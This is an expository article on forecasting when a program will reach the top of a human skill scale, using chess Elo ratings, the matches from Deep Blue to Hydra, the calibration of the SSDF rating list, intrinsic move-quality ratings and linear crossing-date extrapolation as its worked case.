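# Forecasting when a computer program will reach the top of a human skill scale, with chess as the reference case

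## Elo ratings and the rise of chess programs

Computer chess goes back to 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon published a plan for a chess-playing program. Alan Turing soon followed with a procedure of his own. The computers of the time could not run it, so he had to work through it by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes a move (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). In May 1997 IBM's machine Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. During the 47 years in between, many people tried to predict when a program would beat the world champion.

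Their question now comes up in other fields. Successive programs have reached higher levels on a scale of human skill, and someone wants to know in which year one will match the best human. Chess is a good practice case because its rules are fixed, so a program from 1957 and one from 2026 face the same task. Its players also have numerical ratings, and a program can earn one by playing against them. Finally, the outcome is known, so old forecasts can be checked against it. But knowing the outcome also lets anyone find a method that would have given the right year, so a method should be judged by whether a forecaster had reason to choose it at the time.

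Shannon gave another reason for studying chess, quoted by Prost (2012) in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*: its solutions have "a continuous range of 'quality'" rather than being simply right or wrong. A forecaster needs that range because an all-or-nothing skill leaves no earlier progress to extrapolate. Programmers also could not avoid gradual improvement by solving the game completely. A game starts with 32 pieces, but tables of perfect play exist only for positions with up to seven, and even those fill 140 terabytes, according to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

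### How the Elo system works

The ratings come from a system by Arpad Elo, which the US chess federation adopted in 1960 and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, had taken over by 1971. Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, reduces it to one axiom: a lead of x rating points over an opponent corresponds to a certain expected score. The expected score is the share of the points a player should win over a series of games, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. The usual formula is

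expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

With a lead of 0, the power of ten is 1 and the expected score is 1/2, as it must be for equal players. With a lead of 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76. With a lead of 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives 0.91. Over ten games, the expected totals for these leads are 5, 7.6 and 9.1 points. The ratio between the two players' expected scores grows by a factor of ten for every 400 points of lead, so it is 10 to 1 at 400 and 100 to 1 at 800. Plotted against the lead, the expected score forms a logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens out towards 0 at one end and 1 at the other.

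Rating systems have also used other curves. The US federation started with the cumulative normal curve and later changed to the logistic one. The official regulations, FIDE (2023), use a printed table, which gives 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92 for the same three leads. An older handbook text, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the table. Results in real games differ slightly from both. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that favourites scored 88.2 per cent in 836 games where the lead was exactly 400 points. The formula gives that score for a lead of about 350. The scale is therefore somewhat stretched, but it is still usable for forecasting over decades.

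After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings change. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most other players and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A grandmaster who plays an opponent rated 200 points lower would gain 10 × (1 − 0.76) = 2.4 points for a win and lose 7.6 for a loss. FIDE estimates that at K = 10 a rating turns over in about 75 games, so a top player's rating reflects a fairly long stretch of play.

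Programs mostly did not have 75 games. To place one on the human scale, its makers entered it in tournaments and ran the formula backwards, from the score to the rating that would have predicted it. This figure is the performance rating. A program that takes 75 per cent of the points from opponents who average 2400 performs at 2593, because FIDE's table turns a score of 0.75 into a lead of 193. The method has two weak spots:

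- A perfect score has no answer. The formula would need an infinite lead, and FIDE's table prints a nominal 800.
- Small samples swing a lot. Regan counts at most a dozen games under standard tournament conditions for each major version of a program. In a twelve-game sample with an even score, turning one loss into a win raises the performance rating by 57 points. The US federation labels a rating from 25 or fewer games "provisional".

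The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change its predictions. A rating has meaning within its rating pool, the set of players whose ratings come from games against each other. Whether engine and human ratings belong to one pool needs separate treatment.

### Landmarks on the scale

The levels that come up again and again in the forecasts are these:

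- About 800: a beginner. This is the bottom of the human range in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a page from a group that studies AI forecasting. The number is loose, as FIDE's own list only begins at 1400.
- About 1500: an average club player, in Prost's rough guide.
- 2200: a master.
- 2400: the level for the title of International Master.
- 2500: the level for grandmaster.
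- 2851: Kasparov's peak, on the lists of July 1999 and January 2000.
- 2882: the highest rating any human has had, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014.

Carlsen's record rating of 2882 still stands. Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026) gives his rating on the December 2026 FIDE list as 2804 and says he is the only player above 2800 and has been ranked first continuously since July 2011. ChessStats' *Carlsen, Magnus* still lists May 2014 as his peak, so if nobody has ranked above him since 2011, nobody else can have passed 2882 in that time.

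The top human rating changes slowly. Kasparov reached 2851 two years after his loss to Deep Blue, so nobody forecasting in 1990 could have used that number. The all-time record has since risen by 31 points, and the best player of December 2026 is 78 points below the record. AI Impacts says the record is probably higher than it would have been without engines, because top players learn from them.

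Carlsen's record rating is 2,082 points above a beginner's, and 1,700 of those points lie below grandmaster level. A program that gained points at a steady rate would spend about four fifths of its climb reaching grandmaster level and the remaining fifth getting from there to Carlsen's record.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess-playing program, usually called an engine, combines search with evaluation. It lists its own legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth, which is counted in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. An evaluation function then assigns a number to the position at the end of each line. Most of that number is material. In Regan's account, a knight or bishop is worth 3 to 3.5 pawns, a rook about 5 and a queen 8.5 to 10, with corrections for things like the safety of the king and the freedom of the pieces.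 The engine works back from these numbers to the present position, keeping the highest number when it is its own turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's, since a good opponent will pick the reply that does most harm. It then plays the move with the highest resulting number. If the engine's queen can take a pawn that another pawn protects, a one-ply search stops after the capture and counts a pawn won, while a two-ply search includes the recapture that loses the queen. Extra depth helps mostly by revealing replies like this, which is why Shannon already wanted programs to follow captures and checks past the nominal depth until the position went quiet.

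Searching deeper takes much more computation because every ply multiplies the number of positions. Thompson and colleagues use a simplified game with ten moves at each turn, in which four plies give 10^4 = 10,000 positions to evaluate and six plies give 10^6, a million. Real positions offer 30 to 40 legal moves, so two more plies multiply the work by roughly a thousand. Programmers reduced this work with alpha-beta search, which drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move the engine has already found. With good move ordering, alpha-beta cuts the factor per ply to about 6 without changing the result. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a twelve-ply search would have taken more than 500 years with a factor of 35 per ply, but about eleven seconds with a factor of 6. Later engines spend less computation on moves that look unpromising,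 at some risk of missing a good one, and Regan puts their factor below 2. Each further ply still multiplies the work, so the growth of computing power became central to forecasts of playing strength.

### Programs on the scale

For twenty years after the first complete chess program, the best programs were much weaker than a good amateur with tournament experience. Progress in the 1980s came largely from special hardware in machines such as Belle, built at Bell Laboratories, and Hitech and Deep Thought, built by separate groups at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, Hitech's and Deep Thought's wins over grandmasters in 1989 made the world title seem within reach, and late that year the prospect of recognition drew IBM into the project that led to Deep Blue. Today's engines run on ordinary computers and are rated on enormous numbers of games against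 one another. The testing group CCRL (2026) based its May 2026 blitz list on nearly two million games.

| Year | Program | Milestone | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | First complete chess program | About 800 | AI Impacts |
| 1967 | MacHack | First program to play in a tournament | About 1500 | Thompson and colleagues; Prost |
| Early 1980s | Cray Blitz and Belle | First provisional ratings at master level | Above 2200 | Regan |
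| 1988 | Hitech | First program past 2400 | Above 2400 | Regan |
| 1988–89 | Deep Thought | First tournament win over a grandmaster and first grandmaster-level rating | 2552 | Regan |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Match win over Kasparov | Too few games to fix one | Computer History Museum |
| 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | First place on a blitz list for engines | 3792 | CCRL |

The early ratings are much less reliable than the later ones. The 800 for Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe, comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find where he got it. That point alone is too weak to support an estimated rate of progress. MacHack's 1500 is an estimate for an early version, and the program drew one game and lost four in its first tournament. By the late 1980s, programs were playing strong humans often enough for their ratings to be meaningful, though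 the samples were still small.

The forecast also depends on which programs one follows. The strongest machines of the day set the milestones up to 1997, whatever they cost, while ordinary buyers had far weaker ones. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests engines on hardware that people can buy, began its list in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation in first place at 1631. Cray Blitz and Belle had already passed 2200 by then, about 570 points higher. The Swedish list later became the standard long series. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses it for every year from 1985 to 2023, with the values up to 2019 copied by hand from a video. A forecaster who fits a line to that series is forecasting engines on consumer hardware, and should expect a later date than for a machine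 like Deep Blue.

Today the leading engines are rated well above 3500 on every major list, but the lists disagree on the exact ratings. The Swedish list had its top engine at 3558 in July 2020. The blog Chess Engines Diary (2025) rated a version of Stockfish at 3759 in December 2025, from a database of 788,872 games, compared with the 3792 on CCRL's blitz list five months later. Differences in opponents, hardware and thinking time can all shift ratings, and Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, strongly advises readers to compare several lists. In that post, Stockfish 18 is rated 3829 on one CCRL list and 4093 on another, both for variants of chess that shuffle the pieces at the start.

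## Deciding what counts as reaching the top

The question of when a program will beat the best human can refer to at least four different events. In chess they happened in different years:

- A program wins one game against the world champion: 1996.
- A program wins a match against the world champion: 1997.
- Programs beat top humans reliably: 2005 or 2006, depending on how much evidence one asks for.
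- A program holds a higher rating than any human has had: 2006 on the best-known list, though plausible corrections to that list move the date to anywhere between about 2002 and 2008.

The crossing date, when a program first reaches the human top, can therefore vary by up to a decade depending on the definition. Each definition also needs its own kind of data. The first needs only the score of a single game, while the second needs a match that somebody is willing to organise. The reliability definition needs a run of games against several strong players. The rating definition needs a scale on which humans and engines are comparable, which is the hardest of these to get.

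### The matches from 1996 to 2006

Garry Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, with three wins, two draws and one loss. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, with two wins, three draws and one loss. IBM then retired the machine.

Programs and the best humans stayed about level for several years after that. In *Man vs Machine*, Sonas (2003) collected all the non-blitz games he could find between programs on state-of-the-art hardware and humans rated 2700 or higher. The last seven matches or tournaments had all ended level, and neither side had won one in five years. Two of the draws were long matches. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. Kasparov also drew 2–2 with X3D Fritz in November 2003, after Sonas had made his count.

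In the second part of his ChessBase series, Sonas grouped the human players by rating. Programs had begun to beat players rated below 2550 decisively, with at least four more wins than losses in each of their last seven tournaments against them. Players rated between 2550 and 2700 were scoring 35 to 40 per cent against programs, the same as a few years earlier. He concluded that the top humans were improving as fast as the programs, and that the two sides might still be level ten years later.

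The deadlock at the top ended less than two years later. In June 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, 5.5–0.5 over six games in London (ChessBase, *Adams vs Hydra*, 2005). According to Chess Scotland (2005), Adams did not try to play in an anti-computer style. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Kramnik, 4–2, so the Computer History Museum's description of 1997 as the only time a world champion lost to a computer is out of date.

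### How much a six-game match can show

A match between two equally strong players usually has a winner, so a win by one point is weak evidence of superiority. The exact chance depends on the draw rate. Sonas (2003), in *Putting his money where his stats are*, counts seven decisive games among the twelve that Kasparov played against Deep Blue, which leaves five draws. Take that rate, 5/12, and suppose that the players are equal and that the games are independent. Each player then wins any given game with probability 7/24, or about 0.29. (This ignores the advantage of the white pieces, which each player has three times.)

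A six-game match ends level if both players win the same number of games, k, and draw the rest. The probability of that is

6! / (k! × k! × (6 − 2k)!) × (7/24)^(2k) × (5/12)^(6 − 2k)

For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this comes to 0.5, 7.7, 11.3 and 1.2 per cent, a total of about 21 per cent. The two players share the remaining 79 per cent equally, so an equal player wins the match by a point or more about 40 per cent of the time. The draw rate has little effect on this result. Eight of the fourteen games in the matches of 2002 and early 2003 were drawn, and at that rate the chance is 38 per cent.

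The same calculation works for unequal players if one keeps the draw rate at 5/12 and takes the expected score from the Elo formula:

| Program's true lead over the human | Program wins the match | Match drawn | Human wins the match | Program wins by exactly 3.5–2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 points | 11% | 14% | 76% | 7% |
| 0 | 40% | 21% | 40% | 18% |
| +100 points | 76% | 14% | 11% | 20% |

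The program's win alone favours a 100-point rating lead over a 100-point deficit by about seven to one. The exact score of 3.5–2.5 favours it by less than three to one, because a stronger program would often have won by more. That score is almost as likely between equals as it is when the program leads by 100 points. Within two standard errors, the 1997 result is compatible with Deep Blue being anywhere from about 170 points weaker than Kasparov to about 370 points stronger.

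Soon after the match, David Levy, an International Master who had followed computer chess for three decades, also asked whether the result in New York meant that Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov (Levy, 1997). After weighing past predictions and two extrapolations of playing strength, he placed Deep Blue clearly among the world's top four, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. This leaves open whether the machine was first or fourth. AI Impacts similarly points out that Deep Blue's match win does not imply a higher rating than Kasparov's.

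Winning one game is a much weaker test. In 1996 Deep Blue took a third of the points, which corresponds to a deficit of 120 rating points. A program with that expected score and a draw rate of 5/12 has a one in eight chance of winning each game and a 55 per cent chance of winning at least one game in six. Deep Blue's one win in 1996 is therefore roughly what one would expect from a clearly weaker player.

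Both definitions also depend on how often people arrange a contest. A program 100 points weaker than the champion has an 11 per cent chance of winning a single six-game match, but a 43 per cent chance of winning at least one match if it plays five. A forecaster who predicts the first match win is therefore also predicting how many matches sponsors will pay for, which was two in Deep Blue's case.

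Some of the later results are much stronger evidence than others. A program equal to its opponent would score 4–2 or better in a six-game match about 21 per cent of the time, so Kramnik's defeat in 2006 proves little on its own. It would score 5.5 or more only 0.6 per cent of the time, so Hydra's win over Adams is far better evidence, although Adams was not the best human.

A table of human–computer events in Regan also includes two in Bilbao, where programs scored 8.5 out of 12 in 2004 and 8 out of 12 in 2005. Together with the Adams and Kramnik matches, that makes 26 points from 36 games, or 72 per cent. Even if we assume there were no draws, which makes the sampling error as large as possible, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is about 58 per cent. Hydra alone scored 12 out of 14. These totals mix several programs and opponents of different strength, but they support a date of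 2005 or 2006 for reliable superiority much better than any single match does.

### Preparation, fatigue and trust

The calculation above treats each player's strength as fixed, but strength depends on the conditions of play, and one condition in 1997 favoured the machine. Grandmasters prepare for an opponent by studying that person's earlier games to find openings that lead to positions the opponent handles badly. The IBM team could study Kasparov's whole career, while Kasparov could study only the games he had played against Deep Blue in 1996, and IBM had rebuilt the machine since then. Kramnik had access to Deep Fritz before their drawn match in 2002. Deep Blue never played again, so nobody can say how many points the difference in preparation was worth, but a rule that ignores preparation will give an earlier crossing date than one that requires the human to have had a chance to prepare.

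Match length also matters. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, found that programs did progressively better as a match against one human went on, but not as a tournament went on. He thought fatigue was the most likely cause, though players might also have used up their prepared surprises in the early games. For the X3D Fritz match, he estimated that the human player lost 40 rating points of strength in games three and four, and would have lost 130 in games five and six had they been played. The average loss over six games would be about 57 points. If the estimate is right, a program somewhat weaker than a fresh champion would have an even chance in a six-game match.

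Sonas's forecast for that match relied heavily on judgement. He started from Kasparov's official rating of 2830 and a guess of 2760 for Fritz. He then took 45 points off Kasparov, whose attacking style had historically done worse against computers than his rating predicted, and added the fatigue effect. From these figures he estimated a 48 per cent chance that Kasparov would win, a 22 per cent chance that Fritz would win and a 30 per cent chance of a drawn match. Sonas had worked on computer ratings for a year and still wrote that he was unclear on the best way to produce them.

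The programmer Chrilly Donninger raised the same problem about human ratings in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* (2003), which questioned whether a player's rating against humans holds against a machine. If it does not, the best human has two ratings, and a forecaster has to specify which one the program must pass.

After losing in 1997, Kasparov suggested that human players had intervened on the machine's behalf in the second game, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. A forecaster doesn't need to take a view on this, but the dispute shows why the rules for an event should specify who keeps the machine's records and who may inspect them.

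### The Swedish list as a measuring instrument

Ratings avoid some of these problems because they rest on many games. But engines play very few of their games against humans. Regan estimates that notable human–computer contests under standard tournament conditions amount to a few hundred games in 40 years. Sonas, who included weaker opponents, counted 742 over fifteen years. Most evidence of engine strength comes from engines playing each other, and the longest-running record of those games is the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF).

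The association described its methods in a set of questions and answers in 1995. Members tested programs at home on their own computers, at a tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours. Two programs normally played a match of 20 games. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games. A program needed 100 games to get on the list. Testers avoided pairing programs more than 400 rating points apart because they considered those games uninformative. They also tried to include old programs among the opponents, because programmers tuned their programs' openings against current rivals.

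Each rating came with a 95 per cent margin of error. Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium, for example, was rated 2440, with a margin of +54 and −49. The association warned readers not to treat differences of 10 to 20 points as significant. First estimates were sometimes far off. Mephisto Polgar entered at 2057 after 94 games and was at 1973 after 1,693.

These margins cover only the programs' ratings relative to one another, not their level against human players. To set that level, SSDF had its programs play several hundred tournament games against Swedish players and shifted the whole list to match the results. This put the list on the Swedish national scale. SSDF estimated that US ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength, so the choice of national scale alone could move a crossing date by years.

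The list then kept turning out too high. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* gives the corrections:

| Year | Change to the level of the whole list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

All of the corrections are downward, and they total about 280 points. If the errors had been random, some should have been upward.

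Sonas explains how such a drift can arise. Suppose a new program searches 17 plies deep and an older one 15 or 16. The new program finds everything the older one does and a little more, so it wins most of their games and its rating rises. Humans don't calculate nearly that far ahead, so the extra plies make less difference against them. Improvements to the opening library have a similar effect. A programmer can buy the older programs and play thousands of games against them to find weaknesses in their openings, but humans have different weaknesses. Sonas estimated that the top of the list was rising by about 70 points a year, while results against humans were improving by only about 30.

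Meanwhile, the games linking the list to human ratings were getting old. SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, said in August 2000 that the list's level had not changed since the summer of 1991. It rested on 337 games played between 1987 and 1991, and the association had not managed to arrange any more for many years. For the new level, it used recent games between programs and rated humans that Chris Carson had compiled, which suggested that the list was about 100 points too high. Karlsson doubted that anyone would ever establish how well the SSDF and human scales agreed, because "so many games against humans will never be played."

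The new anchor was also somewhat uncertain. Koroljow (2000) analysed 168 of those games in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, posted on a computer chess forum. The programs had scored 64.3 per cent against humans with an average rating of 2419. He estimated that a single program with the same score would be rated 2542, with a 95 per cent interval of 2504 to 2579. The level was therefore uncertain by nearly 40 points either way, even ignoring differences between the programs and their hardware. According to Sonas, the association's own correction used only about 100 games. The humans in them had an average rating below 2400, and only two of the events included really strong players.

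The strength of the opponents matters because programs' results against humans did not fit the Elo formula well. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, found that programs scored less than expected against players rated more than 100 points below them, and more than expected against players rated above 2600. The program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina in 2003. That score gave it a performance rating of about 2740 in the stronger tournament and 2620 in the weaker one, where its opponents were rated 120 points lower. An anchor based on games against ordinary masters may therefore be wrong for a question about the world champion, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

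### Dating the rating crossover

On the list as published, a program first passed Kasparov's record of 2851 in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) gives the same program 2908 after 933 games, with a margin of +25 and −24. Combining this margin with Koroljow's uncertainty of almost 40 points about the general level gives a total of about 45 points either way, against a lead of 57. Rybka is therefore still narrowly ahead, provided the list had not drifted again since 2000.

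Sonas believed that it had. In July 2003 Shredder 7.04 stood at 2810 on the list after 465 games, as ChessBase reported. A month later Sonas estimated from its games against humans that Shredder's strength was between 2700 and 2720. The effect of such a discrepancy on the crossing date is large:

- Without the correction of 2000, the top of the list would have reached about 2850 in 2002, and Shredder's rating in July 2003 would have been 2910. The crossing would have come three or four years before Rybka's.
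- With a further 100 points off, Rybka 1.2 would have had about 2800 in 2006, short of the record. The crossing would have come by 2008, when SSDF moved to faster test computers and even the fourth program on the list had 3046, according to ChessBase.

A disagreement of 100 points about the rating list's level shifts the date of reaching the top by two to four years in either direction. Playing more games between engines, however many, would not have settled the disagreement.

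The date also depends on which human rating counts as the top. Kasparov's current rating in 2003 was 2830, 21 points below his record. Shredder's 2810 was 20 points below that current rating, a difference SSDF would not have considered significant. A program had therefore arguably tied the best active player in July 2003, during the run of drawn matches, but a clear lead over the all-time record took three more years.

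This problem now matters less for chess because engines are so far ahead of humans. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives Lc0 a rating of 3610 after 297 games, which is 728 points above the highest human rating ever. Nobody knows how large the gap would be in games against humans, but an error of 100 or even 300 points would not change who is ahead. An uncertain anchor matters most around the time of the crossing, when forecasters most need the number.

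### Rating the moves instead of the results

Another way to deal with the shortage of games is to get more information from each one. A six-game match has only six results but several hundred moves. An intrinsic performance rating estimates playing strength from the quality of a player's moves, as evaluated by a strong chess engine.

Around 1980, well before Deep Blue, Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec compiled 24 test positions and gave them to humans of different strengths and to programs. The humans' scores ranged from 2 to 21 correct and rose with their ratings. The programs' scores also broadly matched their existing ratings, such as 2150 for the machine Belle. A forecaster of the time could have used the test, although 24 questions leave little room to distinguish among the strongest players.

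Matej Guid and Bratko later used the engine Crafty to analyze the games of world championship matches. Their basic measure was the average difference in value between the move a player chose and the move Crafty rated best. One worry is that Crafty was weaker than some of the champions whose moves it evaluated. Guid and Bratko report in ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that even considerably weaker programs tend to rank the players in a similar order.

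Regan's version turns such differences into a rating on the human scale:

1. Take every position from the ninth move onwards, leaving out repetitions and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.
2. Have the engine Rybka 3 evaluate essentially all the legal moves to a reported depth of 13.
3. Record how the move actually played compares with the alternatives, making allowance for the larger errors that players make once one side has a clear advantage.
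4. Compare this record with a statistical model fitted to thousands of games by humans rated from 1600 to 2700, and find the rating that fits best.

He also gives error bars of two standard errors. For the main matches the results are as follows:

| Year | Program | Human | Program's score | Program's intrinsic rating | Human's intrinsic rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 2/6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
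| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3.5/6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4/8 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3/6 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz | Kasparov | 2/4 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Adams | 5.5/6 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4/6 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |

Deep Blue's figure is 65 points higher for the match it lost than for the match it won, but the error bars are about 200 points, so there is no sign that it played better in 1997. Kasparov's figures for the two matches are also nearly the same. Judging by the moves, the change in Kasparov's score from 4–2 to 2.5–3.5 could have been luck, which agrees with the calculation for equal players.

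The 1997 row puts Deep Blue 265 points above Kasparov. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is the square root of 190² + 260², or about 320 points, so the interval includes zero and the row doesn't prove that Deep Blue was stronger. The same is true of 1996. Only two of the seven matches show a difference larger than its uncertainty. They are Hydra's win over Adams (335 ± 210) and the drawn match with X3D Fritz (480 ± 430).

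The X3D Fritz row points to a weakness of the method. The program has the higher intrinsic rating in all seven matches, including the one it lost and the three it drew. Regan cautions that the figure really measures similarity to Rybka 3, and engines may resemble one another in ways that win no additional points. It also reflects a player's accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems the player sets for the opponent. He expects the measure to lose resolution somewhere below 3100. Some of the gap may still be real, because all four of Kasparov's figures are below 2800, and Sonas found from results alone that Kasparov did worse against computers than his rating predicted.

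The intrinsic rating is easy to misuse when setting a crossing date. Hitech reached 3085 ± 275 in a 1989 match against the grandmaster Arnold Denker, based on 97 moves, but only 2445 ± 325 in that year's world computer championship. Accepting the first intrinsic rating above Kasparov's record of 2851 would have put the crossing in 1989, with a machine that nobody thought was close to the human top. Requiring the whole error bar to lie above the record moves the date to 1995, when Deep Blue had 3080 ± 220 from three games. That is still too early to be believable, because Deep Blue had 2695 ± 430 in another event that year. Among dozens of noisy estimates, one will exceed the record early by chance. Rybka 3 also didn't exist in the 1990s, so no forecaster of that time could have produced these numbers.

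### A resolution rule

A forecaster who wants others to be able to score a question later should write down its conditions before anyone knows the result. The following rule uses the reliability definition because it is closest to what people usually mean when they say a program is better than the best humans. The rule works for any two-player game with an official human rating list.

**Question.** In which year will programs first show that they are stronger than the best humans at this game?

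1. *Opponents.* A game counts if the human was among the twenty highest-rated players on the official list on the day of play.
2. *Conditions.* The players use the standard tournament time control, and no human plays more than four games in a row against the same program without a week's rest.
3. *Preparation.* At least a month beforehand, the human receives either the program itself or 100 of its recent games.
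4. *Registration.* The organiser publishes the program, its hardware and the number of games before play begins. Every registered game counts, including those from abandoned matches.
5. *Records.* An independent arbiter keeps the program's logs and can ask for any move to be reproduced.
6. *Threshold.* On 31 December each year, the judge adds up all qualifying games from that year and the two before it. The answer is the first year in which there are at least 40 games and the programs have scored at least 62.5 per cent.
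7. *Too few games.* If the closing date arrives without 40 games in any three-year period, the judge declares the question void. The judge does not substitute a rating list or a famous match.

The numbers in the sixth condition come from the same model as before. With 40 games and a draw rate of 5/12, programs that were equal to the humans would reach 25 points about 2.5 per cent of the time. Programs with a true lead of 100 rating points would reach it about 65 per cent of the time, and those with a lead of 200 almost always would. The count is annual because checking after every game would give equal programs many more chances of a lucky streak. A forecaster who expects a different draw rate would need to recalculate the threshold.

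Under this rule, the chess question would not have resolved in 1997. Deep Blue scored 5.5 points in 12 games across its two matches with Kasparov, and the preparation condition would have excluded at least some of those games. The results from 2003 to 2005 come much closer to meeting the rule. Regan's table has exactly 40 games for the two Kasparov matches of 2003, the two Bilbao events and Hydra's match with Adams, and the programs scored 27 points, or 67.5 per cent. If all the Bilbao opponents had ranked in the top twenty and the organisers had met the other conditions, the question would have resolved in 2005. Without the Bilbao games, only 16 remain, and the question would have stayed open.

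The other definitions can be separate questions alongside this one, each with its own date. A question about a match win should specify the minimum number of games and whether the opponent must be the reigning champion. A question about a rating should specify which list to use and whether the program must pass the current best human or the all-time record. It should also require that the list be linked to human play by games from the last few years.

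## Extrapolating ratings against time

The simplest quantitative forecast of when a program's rating will pass the best human's uses two straight lines, showing the best program's rating and the best human's rating over time. The program's line rises quickly and the human's slowly, and the predicted date is where they cross.

### The crossing-date formula

Call the program's present rating R and its slope s, the number of points it gains per year. The human top is H today and rises by g points a year. After x years the program has R + s·x and the best human has H + g·x. Setting these equal gives x = (H − R) / (s − g), so if today's date is t0, the crossing date is

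T = t0 + (H − R) / (s − g)

The numerator is the gap and the denominator is the closing speed. A program that is 300 points behind and closes 30 points a year needs ten years. If s is no larger than g, the program never catches up. Sonas made the same point about the drawn matches of 2003 in his ChessBase series: "Everything depends on whether computers or grandmasters can improve faster". He thought the top humans might even pull ahead again by improving their play against computers.

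A straight line on the Elo scale is a strong assumption. Each 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of expected scores by ten, so a program that gains 40 points a year multiplies that ratio by ten every decade against an opponent whose rating stays the same. Growth in computing power is a reason to expect something like this, but the formula only extends the past trend.

T is the date when the two ratings are equal and the program should score 50 per cent. A lead of 100 points should come 100 / (s − g) years later. The first match win could come before T, because a slightly weaker program can win a short match.

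### Working the formula from 1989

In 1989 the best program was Deep Thought, with a rating of 2552. For the human top, take 2800, which is close to Kasparov's rating at the time. The gap is 248 points. Counting from the start of 1989, three choices of slope give these dates:

- *Recent slope.* The best programs were at about 2200 in 1983, so they gained 352 points in six years, or 59 a year. Then 248 / 59 = 4.2 years, and the crossing comes in early 1993.
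- *Long-run slope.* At 37.6 points a year, the wait is 248 / 37.6 = 6.6 years, which gives the second half of 1995.
- *Long-run slope with improving humans.* If the human top also rises by 5 points a year, the closing speed falls to 32.6. The wait is 7.6 years, and the crossing comes in the second half of 1996.

The last of these is within a year of Deep Blue's win in May 1997, but nobody could have made that forecast in 1989, because the slope of 37.6 comes from a study of computing power and playing strength done long after the outcome was known. The figure of 5 points a year for humans also fits later events suspiciously well. Kasparov's record of 2851, from July 1999, is 51 points above 2800, a rise of 4.9 points a year. From then until Carlsen's record in 2014, the top human rating rose by only about 2 points a year.

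Estimates of the slope differ even in hindsight. Prost calls progress "strikingly linear" from MacHack's 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 for Deep Rybka 3 in 2011, or about 38 points a year. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, draws a steeper line, from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, or 46 points a year. That line would put the crossing in 1994 instead of 1995. Much of the difference comes from Moravec's first rating of 800, which is unsourced.

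What could a forecaster have done with the data of 1989? The available method was to pick an earlier program, draw a line from it to Deep Thought and extend the line to 2800. The result depends on the program picked:

| Starting point | Slope to 1989 | Crossing date if g = 0 | Crossing date if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program, 800 in 1957 | 55 | 1993.5 | 1994.0 |
| MacHack, 1500 in 1967 | 48 | 1994.2 | 1994.8 |
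| First master rating, 2200, dated to 1981 | 44 | 1994.6 | 1995.4 |
| First master rating, 2200, dated to 1983 | 59 | 1993.2 | 1993.6 |
| Hitech, 2400 in 1988 | 152 | 1990.6 | 1990.7 |

The one-year baseline in the Hitech row is useless because most of the 152 points could be noise or the difference between two teams' designs. The two rows for the first master rating differ only in whether they place it at the beginning or the end of the period when Cray Blitz and Belle reached that level, and this changes the forecast date by more than a year. A least-squares line through the ratings for 1957, 1967, 1983 and 1989 rises 53 points a year and crosses 2800 in the second half of 1993.

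Leaving Hitech aside, a forecast made in 1989 would have given a date between 1993 and mid-1995. This range is two to four years too early for the match win, and about ten to thirteen years too early for reliable superiority or for Rybka's rating in 2006. An error of two to four years is quite good for a forecast made eight years ahead with a single division. But all the dates in the table are too early, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the error.

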